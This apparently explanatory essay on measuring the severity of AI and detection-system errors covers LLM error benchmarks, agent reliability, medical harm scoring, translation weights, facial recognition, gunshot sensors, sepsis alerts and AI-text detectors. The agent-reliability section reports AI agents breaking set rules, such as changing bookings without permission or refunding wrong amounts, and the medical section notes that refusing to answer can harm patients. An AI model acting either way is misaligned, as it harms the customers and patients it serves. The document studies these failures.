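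*ERRORQUAKE* put 10,000 questions on subjects such as law, biology and finance to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A correct answer scores 0, a wrong middle name 1, the wrong year for a major event 2, an answer built around the wrong law 3, and an invented court case up to 4. The scale measures how badly an answer misleads, not how much it harms the reader, so an invented novel could score 4 while a drug dose ten times too high might score only 2.5 or 3.

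The paper summarises the severity of each model's errors with a slope, *b*, which seismologists use to describe how much rarer large earthquakes are than small ones. If N(m) is the number of errors with severity m or higher, then

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

where a depends on the total number of errors. Each extra point of severity makes errors 10ᵇ times rarer. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors with severity 1 or higher. With a slope of 1, about 100 of them reach 2 and 10 reach 3. With a slope of 0.5, about 316 reach 2 and 100 reach 3. A lower slope therefore means that a larger share of the errors are severe.

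Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 85 had error rates within 5 percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes. In the paper's main example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered about 58.6% of questions wrong. Their slopes were 0.655 and 1.122, so each extra point of severity made errors 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. The paper's own counts don't show that DeepSeek makes more severe errors, although the slopes seem to imply it. The table gives these counts per million questions, with a second pair of models for comparison.

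| Severity | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 587,000 | 586,000 | 592,000 | 607,000 |
| 1.5 or higher | 150,125 | 208,218 | 122,061 | 193,250 |
| 2 or higher | 69,424 | 99,975 | 56,278 | 95,750 |
| 2.5 or higher | 11,028 | 18,291 | 10,755 | 25,000 |
| 3 or higher | 4,261 | 4,260 | 3,252 | 9,750 |
| 3.5 or higher | 501 | 752 | 250 | 500 |

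DeepSeek and Ministral made the same number of errors at severity 3 or higher, about 17 each in roughly 4,000 answers, and DeepSeek made fewer at most other levels. The slopes are misleading because the paper chose a separate starting point for each model. DeepSeek's line starts at 0.5 and Ministral's at 2.5. If both started at 2.5, the slopes would be about 0.93 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral, much closer together than the paper's slopes.

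Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama-3.1-8B are a better example. Their error rates differ by 1.5 points, but Llama made three times as many errors at severity 3 or higher. A direct comparison of such counts found significant differences in 58 pairs of models with similar error rates, so models can differ in how serious their errors are even when their error rates are similar. The paper describes these differences as an order of magnitude, but the largest gap between such pairs at severity 3 or higher is about 3.5 times.

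The results also depend a lot on the graders. Two model graders scored the same 60,568 answers with an agreement of 0.374, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Averaging their scores raised the reliability to 0.545. Three human experts were more reliable on 519 answers, with 0.66 for a single rater and 0.85 for the average of all three. The 85 pairs come from a much larger set of human scores, but the paper has little information about that set. With model graders, the number of pairs falls to 31.

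The model graders often gave severity scores that were too high. In a manual check of 340 answers that they had scored 2, a third should have been scored 0 or 0.5, including correct answers that were rounded differently from the reference. In a pilot with 100 answers, the graders gave 3 or higher to every answer that a human scored in that range, but the human agreed on only 22% of the answers they put there. If that rate held for all the answers, the table's counts at severity 3 and above would be four or five times too high.

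When the paper reduced the scale from nine levels to five, the ranking of models by slope changed almost completely, with a correlation of only 0.16 between the old and new rankings. Among models that use all their parameters for every word, larger ones seemed to make a higher proportion of severe errors, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and slope. Fixing the starting point at 1.5 reversed this apparent effect, changing the correlation to +0.84.

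Mild errors are much easier to collect than severe ones, so it would help developers to be able to estimate severe errors from mild ones. *ERRORQUAKE* tried this by fitting the slope to errors on easy questions and using it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. Only 4 of 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and the other 17 were too low. The predictions still put the models in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.44.

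Human raters also found that mild and severe errors tended to be of different types. Most of the mildest errors were failures to recall a fact, while 39% of errors in the top half of the severity scale were fabrications. This difference is partly due to the scale itself, because its two highest levels are reserved for fabrications.

An AI wrote all the questions, and the study included no leading proprietary models. Error rates in the study were around 60%, far above those of most products in use, so the pattern may differ where errors are rare.

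### Failures that repeat and failures that don't

An error's consequences also depend on whether anyone can predict it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark.

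The team calculated twelve metrics in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changes in wording or tools, predictability of failures, and safety. To measure consistency of outcomes, it ran each task five times and used the formula

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at the task. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

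Two hypothetical agents each succeed 90% of the time on a set of 100 tasks. Agent A always fails on the same 10 tasks, while Agent B has a 10% chance of failing on any task, independently each time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 90 | about 59 |
| Tasks completed at least once in five runs | 90 | almost always 100 |

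For A, 90 tasks have p = 1 and 10 have p = 0, and each contributes 1. For B, every task has p = 0.9 and contributes 0.8², or 0.64. With only five runs, chance variation would raise B's measured consistency to about 0.71 on average.

Rabanser and colleagues consider an agent like A easier to manage, because its developer can find the 10 tasks and fix them or give them to a person. Until someone finds those tasks, a user who needs one of them gets a failure every time. With B, trying again usually works, provided the user can recognise a failure and the failed attempt did no damage. For example, a correct second attempt doesn't undo a refund sent to the wrong person.

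An agent that fails at everything also gets a consistency score of 1, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on the customer-service tasks and barely noticeable on the research tasks. Agents often failed tasks that they had completed in another run, even though the team had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it. The agents usually handled simulated technical faults, but many did worse when the team reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

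Rabanser and colleagues argue that high accuracy ensures reliability only when it is near 100%, which agents have not reached on realistic tasks. In the example above, two very different kinds of agent could both have 90% accuracy.

For safety, the team had a language model look for violations of set rules, such as changing a booking without permission or refunding the wrong amount. A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If a task involves several violations, only the worst counts. The safety score is

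safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of violations)

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team left safety out because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. Suppose an agent causes a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks, giving it a safety score of 0.99. In a four-part average, those violations would lower the total by only 0.0025, and a 0.01 rise in the consistency score would cancel that out. The researchers therefore treat safety as a separate requirement that good scores elsewhere can't offset.

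Agents whose errors differ in seriousness can also get the same safety score. An agent that skips a minor check in 4 tasks out of 100 scores 0.99, because a low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25 and 0.04 × 0.25 is 0.01. An agent that exposes a customer's private data in 1 task out of 100 also scores 0.99, because that violation has a weight of 1. Publishing the number of violations at each severity level would distinguish the two agents.

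Newer models broke the rules much less often, and high-severity violations were rare. But even if a model had no high-severity violations in its 130 runs (five runs of each of 26 tasks), its true rate could be as high as 2.3%, or higher because repeated runs of the same task aren't independent.

### Physicians' judgements of potential harm

A general severity scale can't capture what a wrong answer would do to a patient. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to judge that harm. Their benchmark, revised in 2026, contains 100 cases based on real questions that Stanford doctors sent to specialists, and ten variants of each. For every case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug. Three physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9.

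A doctor could cause severe harm by leaving out an action rated 9 or by taking one rated 1. The potential harm is moderate for ratings of 8 and 2, and mild for 7 and 3. An automatic grader checks which of the actions a model recommends.

In one case, a patient with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to a cancer drug infusion. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with the infusion, more slowly and with extra medication.

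Across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Many of the accuracy figures in earlier sections come from checking the claims in an answer. If a checker marks only those claims, an answer could score 100% and still leave out the blood test that the patient most needed.

Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better than that. Refusing to answer can therefore harm a patient who needs care.

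These percentages describe potential harm if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan. They don't estimate how many patients AI advice injures, because a doctor might notice a mistake or add a missing test. The grader was also strict and often counted an action as missing if the response only implied it.

By contrast, the researchers counted an action as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise moved it down a level. If each physician independently recognised a truly severe action 80% of the time, all three would do so only 51% of the time, and about half of the severe actions would be counted as moderate.

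Wu and colleagues report 95.5% concordance among physicians on appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they count three ratings as concordant if they fall within a three-point range. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as concordant, although they mean mild, moderate and severe harm. The 95.5% is good evidence that physicians agreed on what to do, but weaker evidence that they agreed on how harmful it would be not to do it. Under a stricter definition, which allows at most one rating to differ, and only by one point, concordance is 84%.

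The automatic grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (0.80 versus 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). This comparison covers whether an answer included a particular action. The grader did not have to judge how serious each omission would be, because the physicians had already decided that.

Having models judge severity as well is cheaper but less dependable. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used five language models to score 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm, including false information, unfair treatment and loss of privacy. An answer counted as critical if the models' median score for any kind of harm reached 0.4 out of 1. In one set of exam questions, 13.4% of answers were critical, compared with 2.9% in a set of research questions.

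The five graders' scores differed widely. One gave scores for social harm about twice the panel's average, and another gave scores for false information 60% below average. Taking the middle score limits the influence of any one grader, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. The model that wrote the answers was also one of the five graders. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite an earlier study in which agreement between model judges was 0.042, or almost none. The panel's results are useful for deciding which answers a physician should read first, but the 13.4% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how many answers could hurt someone.

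### Severity weights in translation

Professional translation has weighted errors by severity for years. A common framework, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), sorts errors by type and severity. *Preliminary Stage*, a tutorial on the framework, gives default weights of 0 for neutral remarks, 1 for minor errors, 5 for major ones and 25 for the most severe. It explains that no single set of weights suits every project, because an error that is critical in one may be minor in another. *LQM* (2026), a recent scheme for machine translation, still uses weights of 1, 5 and 25.

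Severity weights also appear in contracts. The European Parliament's rules for marking translators' work, in the Directorate-General for Translation's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), multiply minor errors by 50, major ones by 150 and critical ones by 1,500. Each type of error can have its own weight as well. The mark is

100 − 100 × (total penalty ÷ number of characters)

In a sample of 1,500 characters, with a type weight of 1, the text loses 3.3 points for a minor error, 10 for a major error, and all 100 for a critical error. Losing every point is consistent with the rules' definition of a critical error as one that makes the text unfit for use.

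In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google (2021) gave minor translation errors a weight of 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell them apart. They left out the critical category, which they thought too subjective for general use. Most punctuation errors had a weight of 0.1, but a missing comma in "Let's eat, grandma" would count as major because it changes the meaning.

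Wu and colleagues also used stability to choose their medical weights of 1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. These were the lowest weights at which small changes hardly affected the ranking of models. This is a sensible way to keep a ranking from depending on an arbitrary choice, but it doesn't show that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm. Stability also isn't guaranteed. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of translation weights, and the best had an average rank correlation of only 0.27.

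A more direct check is to publish the results under several error weightings. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) compared AI systems with 26 human performances of simultaneous interpreting. On one text, system B beat 22 of the 26 when a major error counted as three minor ones, 18 when it counted as ten, and 15 when only major errors counted. On another text, it beat 21 or 22 under every weighting, which makes that result much safer to advertise.

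### Who chooses the weights

The main objection to severity weighting is a valid one: weights are value judgements, so a vendor can pick those that favour its product.

| | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 900 | 500 |
| Major errors | 40 | 60 |
| Critical errors | 2 | 16 |

The total penalty, where lower is better, depends on the weights.

| Weights for minor, major and critical | Product X | Product Y | Better |
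|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (a plain error count) | 942 | 576 | Y |
| 1, 2, 4 (as in Rabanser and colleagues) | 988 | 684 | Y |
| 1, 5, 25 (as in *LQM*) | 1,150 | 1,200 | X |
| 1, 3, 30 (as in the European Parliament's rules) | 1,080 | 1,160 | X |
| 1, 8, 24 (as in Wu and colleagues) | 1,268 | 1,364 | X |

The maker of X would choose one of the last three rows, but the maker of Y could advertise 99.4% accuracy against 99.1% for X without mentioning weights. The plain count is also a weighting, one that treats a critical error as no worse than a minor one. Few people would defend that weighting if someone proposed it openly, but it gets less scrutiny because it doesn't look like a choice. The objection is a good reason to distrust a single weighted score from a vendor, but it applies just as much to a single accuracy figure.

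Publishing the first table avoids the problem by letting readers apply their own weights. A hospital could reject Y because of its 16 critical errors, while someone who drafts informal emails might prefer it for its lower total.

Sometimes the counts settle the comparison without any weights. If the weights are w₁ for minor errors, w₂ for major and w₃ for critical, the total penalty equals

w₁ × (all errors) + (w₂ − w₁) × (major or critical errors) + (w₃ − w₂) × (critical errors)

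As long as the weights rise with severity, none of the multipliers is negative, so a product with fewer errors in all three of these counts has a lower penalty whatever the exact weights are. By this test, Qwen3-Next-80B did better than Llama-3.1-8B in *ERRORQUAKE*, if the two mildest levels count as one band. Neither X nor Y has fewer errors in all three counts, so people can reasonably disagree about which is better.

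Scoring major and minor errors separately can also show differences that are lost in a total. Freitag and colleagues published both scores alongside the total for ten Chinese-to-English translations of the same texts, two of them by people. One of the human translations had the worst score of the ten for minor errors and the second-best for major errors.

Vendors can report benchmark results selectively even when someone else sets the scoring weights. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's clinical tool came first on the NOHARM benchmark, with a weighted score of 86.15% and potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases. But Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe-error rates among the four clinical tools. *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026) lists systems that Doximity's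 tool beat on the same benchmark, but doesn't mention AMBOSS or give a score.

Counting errors by severity still requires someone to decide where to draw the line between levels. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) grades translation errors from 1 to 4 and treats 3 and 4 as major. If 2 also counted as major, so would every error that changes the wording but leaves the message mostly clear. A vendor could likewise keep its count of critical errors low by requiring all graders on a panel to agree that an error is critical. But if the vendor publishes its definitions and voting rule, other graders can apply them to the same answers and see whether they get similar counts.

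## Audits of detection systems in hospitals, policing and schools

Face-recognition cameras, gunshot sensors and programs that check hospital records for signs of sepsis look for something rare and raise an alert when they seem to have found it. Unlike chatbots, they usually produce no answer for a grader to read, and when they miss a case they produce no alert. Their accuracy figures depend mostly on whether the publisher divides the errors by everything the system examined or only by its alerts.

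### Four outcomes and a base rate

Suppose police cameras scan 100,000 people, 10 of whom are on a watch list of people the police are looking for. The cameras pick out 9 of those 10 and wrongly flag 100 other people.

| | On the watch list | Not on the watch list |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 true alerts | 100 false alerts |
| No alert | 1 miss | 99,890 correct silences |

The cameras raise false alerts for 0.1% of the people scanned, but 92% of the 109 alerts are false. A seller could also advertise 99.9% accuracy, because the cameras classify 99,899 people correctly. Like the software that never reports a tumour, cameras that never raised an alert would score even higher, at 99.99%.

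The 0.1% is a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged, and the 92% helps an officer decide how far to trust an alert. Neither figure includes people the cameras should have flagged but missed.

The share of alerts that are false depends on the base rate, *b*, as well as on the system's hit rate, *h*, and its false-alert rate among people who are not on the list, *f*:

false share of alerts = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + hb]

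If 1,000 of the 100,000 people were on the list, the same cameras would find 900 of them and wrongly flag about 99 others. Only about 10% of alerts would be false, even though the software is the same. The share of false alerts measured in one place therefore can't be applied to another where the target is rarer.

### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police puts cameras in busy streets and compares each passing face with a watch list. The software gives every comparison a similarity score. If a score passes a threshold the police have set, an officer gets an alert and decides whether to stop the person.

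The best-known criticism of the system's accuracy is Fussey and Murray's (2019) *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. The two University of Essex researchers watched six trial deployments, which produced 42 alerts that they could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 alerts as not credible and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the system had misidentified 14 and correctly identified 8.

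Only eight of the 42 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system were correct (19%), and the press reported that the system was 81% inaccurate. The 81% figure counts the four people who got away as errors, although nobody checked who they were. Among the 22 people stopped, the error rate was 64%. Most alerts were wrong by either measure. Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the Met attacked the findings.

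The same generation of software looked far better when errors were counted per face. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, puts the software's false-alert rate at about 1 in 1,000 people who walked past. This is consistent with the Essex figures because very few of those people were on a watch list.

The Metropolitan Police still gives its headline rate of false alerts per face. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, a rate of 0.0003%. The force also publishes a log of every deployment, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which lets anyone calculate the rate per alert. Between 6 January and 16 October 2026, the log records 17 confirmed false alerts among about 2,880 alerts and 4.6 million faces, or 0.6% of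 alerts and 1 in 270,000 faces. The system now does well by either measure. In 2020, false alerts made up 87.5% of alerts, according to South West Londoner.

The 0.6% could be somewhat too low. About 50 more alerts are listed as true but unconfirmed, and if all of them were false, the rate would be 2.3%. A few rows also don't add up, and one gives a false-alert rate of 0.00008% for a single error among 12,308 faces, which is a hundred times too low. These problems wouldn't make false alerts common, but they show why the raw counts are more useful than the percentages.

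The log has no column for misses, because nobody knows how many people on the watch list walked past unnoticed. Mansfield's team at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) could measure misses because it sent volunteers through the crowds at five deployments and later ran the footage against a test watch list that included them. At a threshold of 0.6, the newer software found 89% of the volunteers and, with a list of 10,000 faces, raised about one false alert per 6,000 people. The hit rate for people under 20 was only 83%, partly because taller people blocked the cameras' view of them on a crowded day.

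The Met's log lists a minimum threshold of 0.64. This stricter setting is probably a large part of why the Met's false-alert rate is about 45 times lower than in Mansfield's test. A higher threshold also makes misses more likely, so a reader shouldn't combine the 89% from one setting with the 1 in 270,000 from another.

A result from another force shows how much the base rate matters. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

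| Force and period | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Met, 2026 to mid-October | 1 in 270,000 | 0.6% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | 1 in 330,000 | 100% |
| Sussex Police, three months | 0 in 180,000 | 0 of 61 |

The railway trial did slightly better per face than the Met, but it had found nobody. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the cameras. Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate based on its 61 alerts, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. By the formula for tests with no failures, up to 4.8% of such alerts could still be false, and the claim doesn't cover misses.

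A correct alert may also result in no further action. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, counts 1,130 arrests in 2025 and 925 people whom officers stopped without further action. Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology, presents the 925 stops as a burden on the public. Not all of them were false alerts. Some people are on the watchlist because a court has set conditions on them, and an officer may stop such a person, find that they are complying and let them go.

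False alerts also vary in how much harm they cause, though each adds one to the count. Of the 10 people falsely flagged in the Met's annual figures, four were never stopped, and officers spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. But in February 2024 officers held Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime volunteer, for about 30 minutes after a false match near London Bridge. Thompson joined a legal challenge to the Met's use of the cameras, and the Met won.

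### False alerts by ethnic group

Eight of the 10 people in the Met's annual figures were Black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025).

The sample is small. With 8 of the 10 false alerts involving Black people, the 95% confidence interval for their share runs from 44% to 97%. But even 44% is more than three times the Black share of London's population, which was 13.5% in the 2021 census. Chance alone is a poor explanation if the city's population is the right comparison. The Met's statement can be correct only if Black people make up a much larger share of those the cameras might confuse with someone on the list than of London's population.

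That is possible, because the Met does not place its cameras at random. Garbett found that 145 of the 231 deployments in 2025 were in wards with a smaller share of white residents than the London average. The make-up of the watch list matters too, since a false match requires a similar face on the list. The annual figures can't be used to separate these causes from a fault in the software, but a Black passer-by faces the same risk whatever the cause. If a fifth of the three million faces belonged to Black people, their risk of a false alert was about 1 in 75,000, compared with 1 in 1.2 million for everyone else.

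Mansfield's test is the Met's best evidence that the software itself is fair. He found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups in false alerts at thresholds of 0.6 and above. However, only seven volunteers had a false match at 0.60, one at 0.62 and none at 0.64, which is too few to reveal anything but an extreme imbalance. At 0.58 and 0.56, where errors were more common, significantly more Black volunteers than white or Asian ones had false matches. Mansfield therefore recommended a threshold of 0.6 or higher, and the Met uses 0.64. The higher threshold makes false alerts rarer for everyone, but those that remain may still be unevenly spread across ethnic groups.

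British police forces also search the Police National Database for faces from still images, using software from another supplier, Cognitec, and this system has a much clearer problem. In *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, Quinn reports that NPL tests of the software found false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Suppose 90% of searches involve white people and 5% involve each of the other two groups. The overall rate would be about 0.5%, which sounds low, but 93% of the false positives would involve Asian or Black people.

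The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had not known about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

Mansfield also tested a search of still images with the Met's own software, which put the right person first every time. But every person in that part of the test was in the database, so the 100% figure doesn't cover searches for people who aren't. Because the system returns its closest matches without applying any threshold, those searches list only wrong people.

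Audits also need to break down hit rates by group. In a test of the Corsight system that Essex Police uses, the hit rate was 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*. The testers did not find the difference statistically significant. If the difference is real, the system is more likely to identify a Black man on the watch list than a white man on it, even if it never flags an innocent person.

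### Gunshot detection

ShotSpotter uses microphones on rooftops and lamp posts to locate gunfire. Staff at the company, now called SoundThinking, listen to each recording before alerting the police. For 2019 to 2021, the company advertised 97% accuracy and a false positive rate below 0.5% across all its customers. Edgeworth Analytics, a consultancy that the company hired, confirmed the calculation.

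The company chose a calculation that depends on police departments reporting errors to it. If officers arrive, find nothing and leave without reporting an error, the alert counts as correct, and a busy department has little reason to file a complaint.

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), a report by the city's inspector general, examined what officers recorded after 50,176 gunshot alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. Excluding the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9%.

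The inspector general also found that some officers cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. If many of those alerts were false, the errors would affect people who were nowhere near the sensor at the time, an effect that no accuracy figure would include.

The company's best reply is that missing evidence doesn't prove a false alert. Revolvers don't eject cartridge cases, people pick cases up, and shots that hit nobody may leave no witness willing to talk. This is right, so the 9.1% doesn't imply a false-alert rate of 90.9%. The inspector general acknowledged that gaps in police records might also have lowered the number of cases with evidence. But the same uncertainty undermines the 97%, because when officers can't tell whether a shot was fired, the lack of an error report from them isn't evidence that the alert was right.

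In a 2024 audit, New York City's comptroller separated unconfirmed alerts from those that the police had judged unfounded, which made the uncertainty easier to see.

| Outcome of alerts in June 2023 | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

The alerts' accuracy is 13% if only confirmed shootings count as correct, and 95% if everything except unfounded alerts does. Of the 169 alerts with a definite outcome, 72% were shootings, but those alerts may not resemble the rest, since a shooting with a victim is much easier to confirm. The confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20% across the eight months the comptroller sampled.

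Neither audit could establish what had caused the unconfirmed sounds. Firing guns at known times and places would show how many shots the sensors miss, but not how often they mistake a firework for a gun. To measure that, auditors would need independent evidence about a random sample of alerts, such as video from nearby cameras. A few hundred alerts would narrow the range of 13% to 95% considerably, if the cameras covered most of the locations.

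### Sepsis prediction

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

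An AUC measures how often a model gives a higher risk score to a patient with the condition than to a patient without it, so it doesn't depend on how common the condition is. It is a reasonable way to compare models, but a nurse can't use it to work out how many alerts to expect on a shift or how many will be false.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

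| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Its overall accuracy was 80%, compared with 93% for a model that never raises an alert. Doctors had also recognised many of the cases themselves. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so it could have alerted doctors to something new in about 7% of sepsis cases.

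Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical approach and ignored the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. Tuning the threshold would change the numbers in the table but not the AUC, which covers every threshold. A stronger objection is that Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Sepsis has no single laboratory test, so some of the gap between 0.63 and 0.76 may come from disagreement about who had it.

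The Michigan study was also limited to one hospital system and didn't test whether alerts help patients. A trial by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested this in a Cleveland emergency department by randomly assigning 598 patients to care with or without visible alerts from Epic's model. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. A system with many false alerts can therefore still be useful, at least where staff have time to check them, though false alerts create extra work and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

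The timing of a prediction matters as much as the threshold. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), also from Michigan, found that the model's AUC was 0.87 when predictions from the whole hospital stay were included. It fell to 0.62 with only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and was close to chance with only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. By the time a doctor orders that test, someone already suspects an infection, and a model can use the order itself as information. A high score after that point is correct but adds little to what the doctor already knows.

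In 2022 Epic revised the model. It changed the definition of sepsis, reduced the model's reliance on doctors' antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own records before using it. These changes address the main criticisms, but they also mean that accuracy can vary between hospitals. A hospital therefore can't rely on Epic's old figures or on Michigan's, and needs its own version of the table above, using only alerts that came before treatment.

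### AI-text detectors

Many schools and universities use software that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a student's work. Companies that sell these detectors often advertise very high accuracy, and the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against one of them, Workado, over its accuracy claim. Turnitin, whose detector is among the most widely used in universities, said in 2023 that it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of documents. It had tested the detector on 800,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT's release. Chatbots can't have written those papers, so the figure is more credible than most.

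Turnitin also chose to count a document as flagged only when the software attributed at least 20% of the text to AI, so an honest essay with 15% of its text highlighted was not a false positive. The company put the false positive rate for individual sentences at about 4%. If these errors were independent, 87% of honest 50-sentence essays would have at least one highlighted sentence. The true share is probably much lower, because Turnitin found that more than half of the wrongly highlighted sentences were right next to AI-written ones. The sentence rate is therefore most relevant to students who used a chatbot for part of an essay and wrote the rest themselves.

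A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of papers can still lead to many false accusations. When Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023, it pointed out that it had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and that 1% of those would be about 750. The share of accusations that are wrong depends on how much cheating there is. Suppose a detector catches 85% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 10% of papers are AI-written, about 10% of its flags will be wrong, but if only 1% are AI-written, about 54% will be.

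| AI-written papers out of 75,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Wrong share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 (1%) | 638 | 743 | 54% |
| 7,500 (10%) | 6,375 | 675 | 10% |
| 22,500 (30%) | 19,125 | 525 | 3% |

A university usually can't know which row of the table applies to it, because the detector is its only measure of how many students cheat. A teacher who is 99% sure that a flagged student cheated has mistaken the share of honest papers that get flagged, which is 1%, for the share of flagged papers that are honest.

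Errors can also be concentrated in one group. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), a Stanford University team ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly called 61% of these essays AI-generated. Eighteen of the essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 were flagged by at least one. The same detectors made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

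This is probably because many detectors measure how predictable each word is. Chatbots tend to choose predictable words, and so do people writing in a language they are still learning. When the team used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to about 12%.

A detector's overall false-positive rate can fall without helping the group it wrongly flags most often. Suppose non-native writers produce 5% of honest essays, and a detector wrongly flags 61% of their essays and 1% of the rest. The overall rate is 4.0%, and non-native writers receive 76% of the false accusations. If the developer then halves the error rate for native speakers, the overall rate falls to 3.5%. The rate for non-native writers is still 61%, and their share of the false accusations rises to 87%.

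The Stanford study tested seven detectors in early 2023 on 91 essays from a single source, so it can't show how common the problem is in products now in use. Turnitin's detector was not among the seven, and the company published its own test later that year in response. For documents of at least 300 words, it reported false positive rates of 1.4% for English learners and 1.3% for native speakers. This is good evidence against the claim that every detector has this bias, but it comes from the seller and excludes shorter documents, for which the company found a larger gap. A school that sets 200-word answers would have to run its own check, using work that its students wrote by hand in class.

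## Crash rates and rare failures of driverless cars

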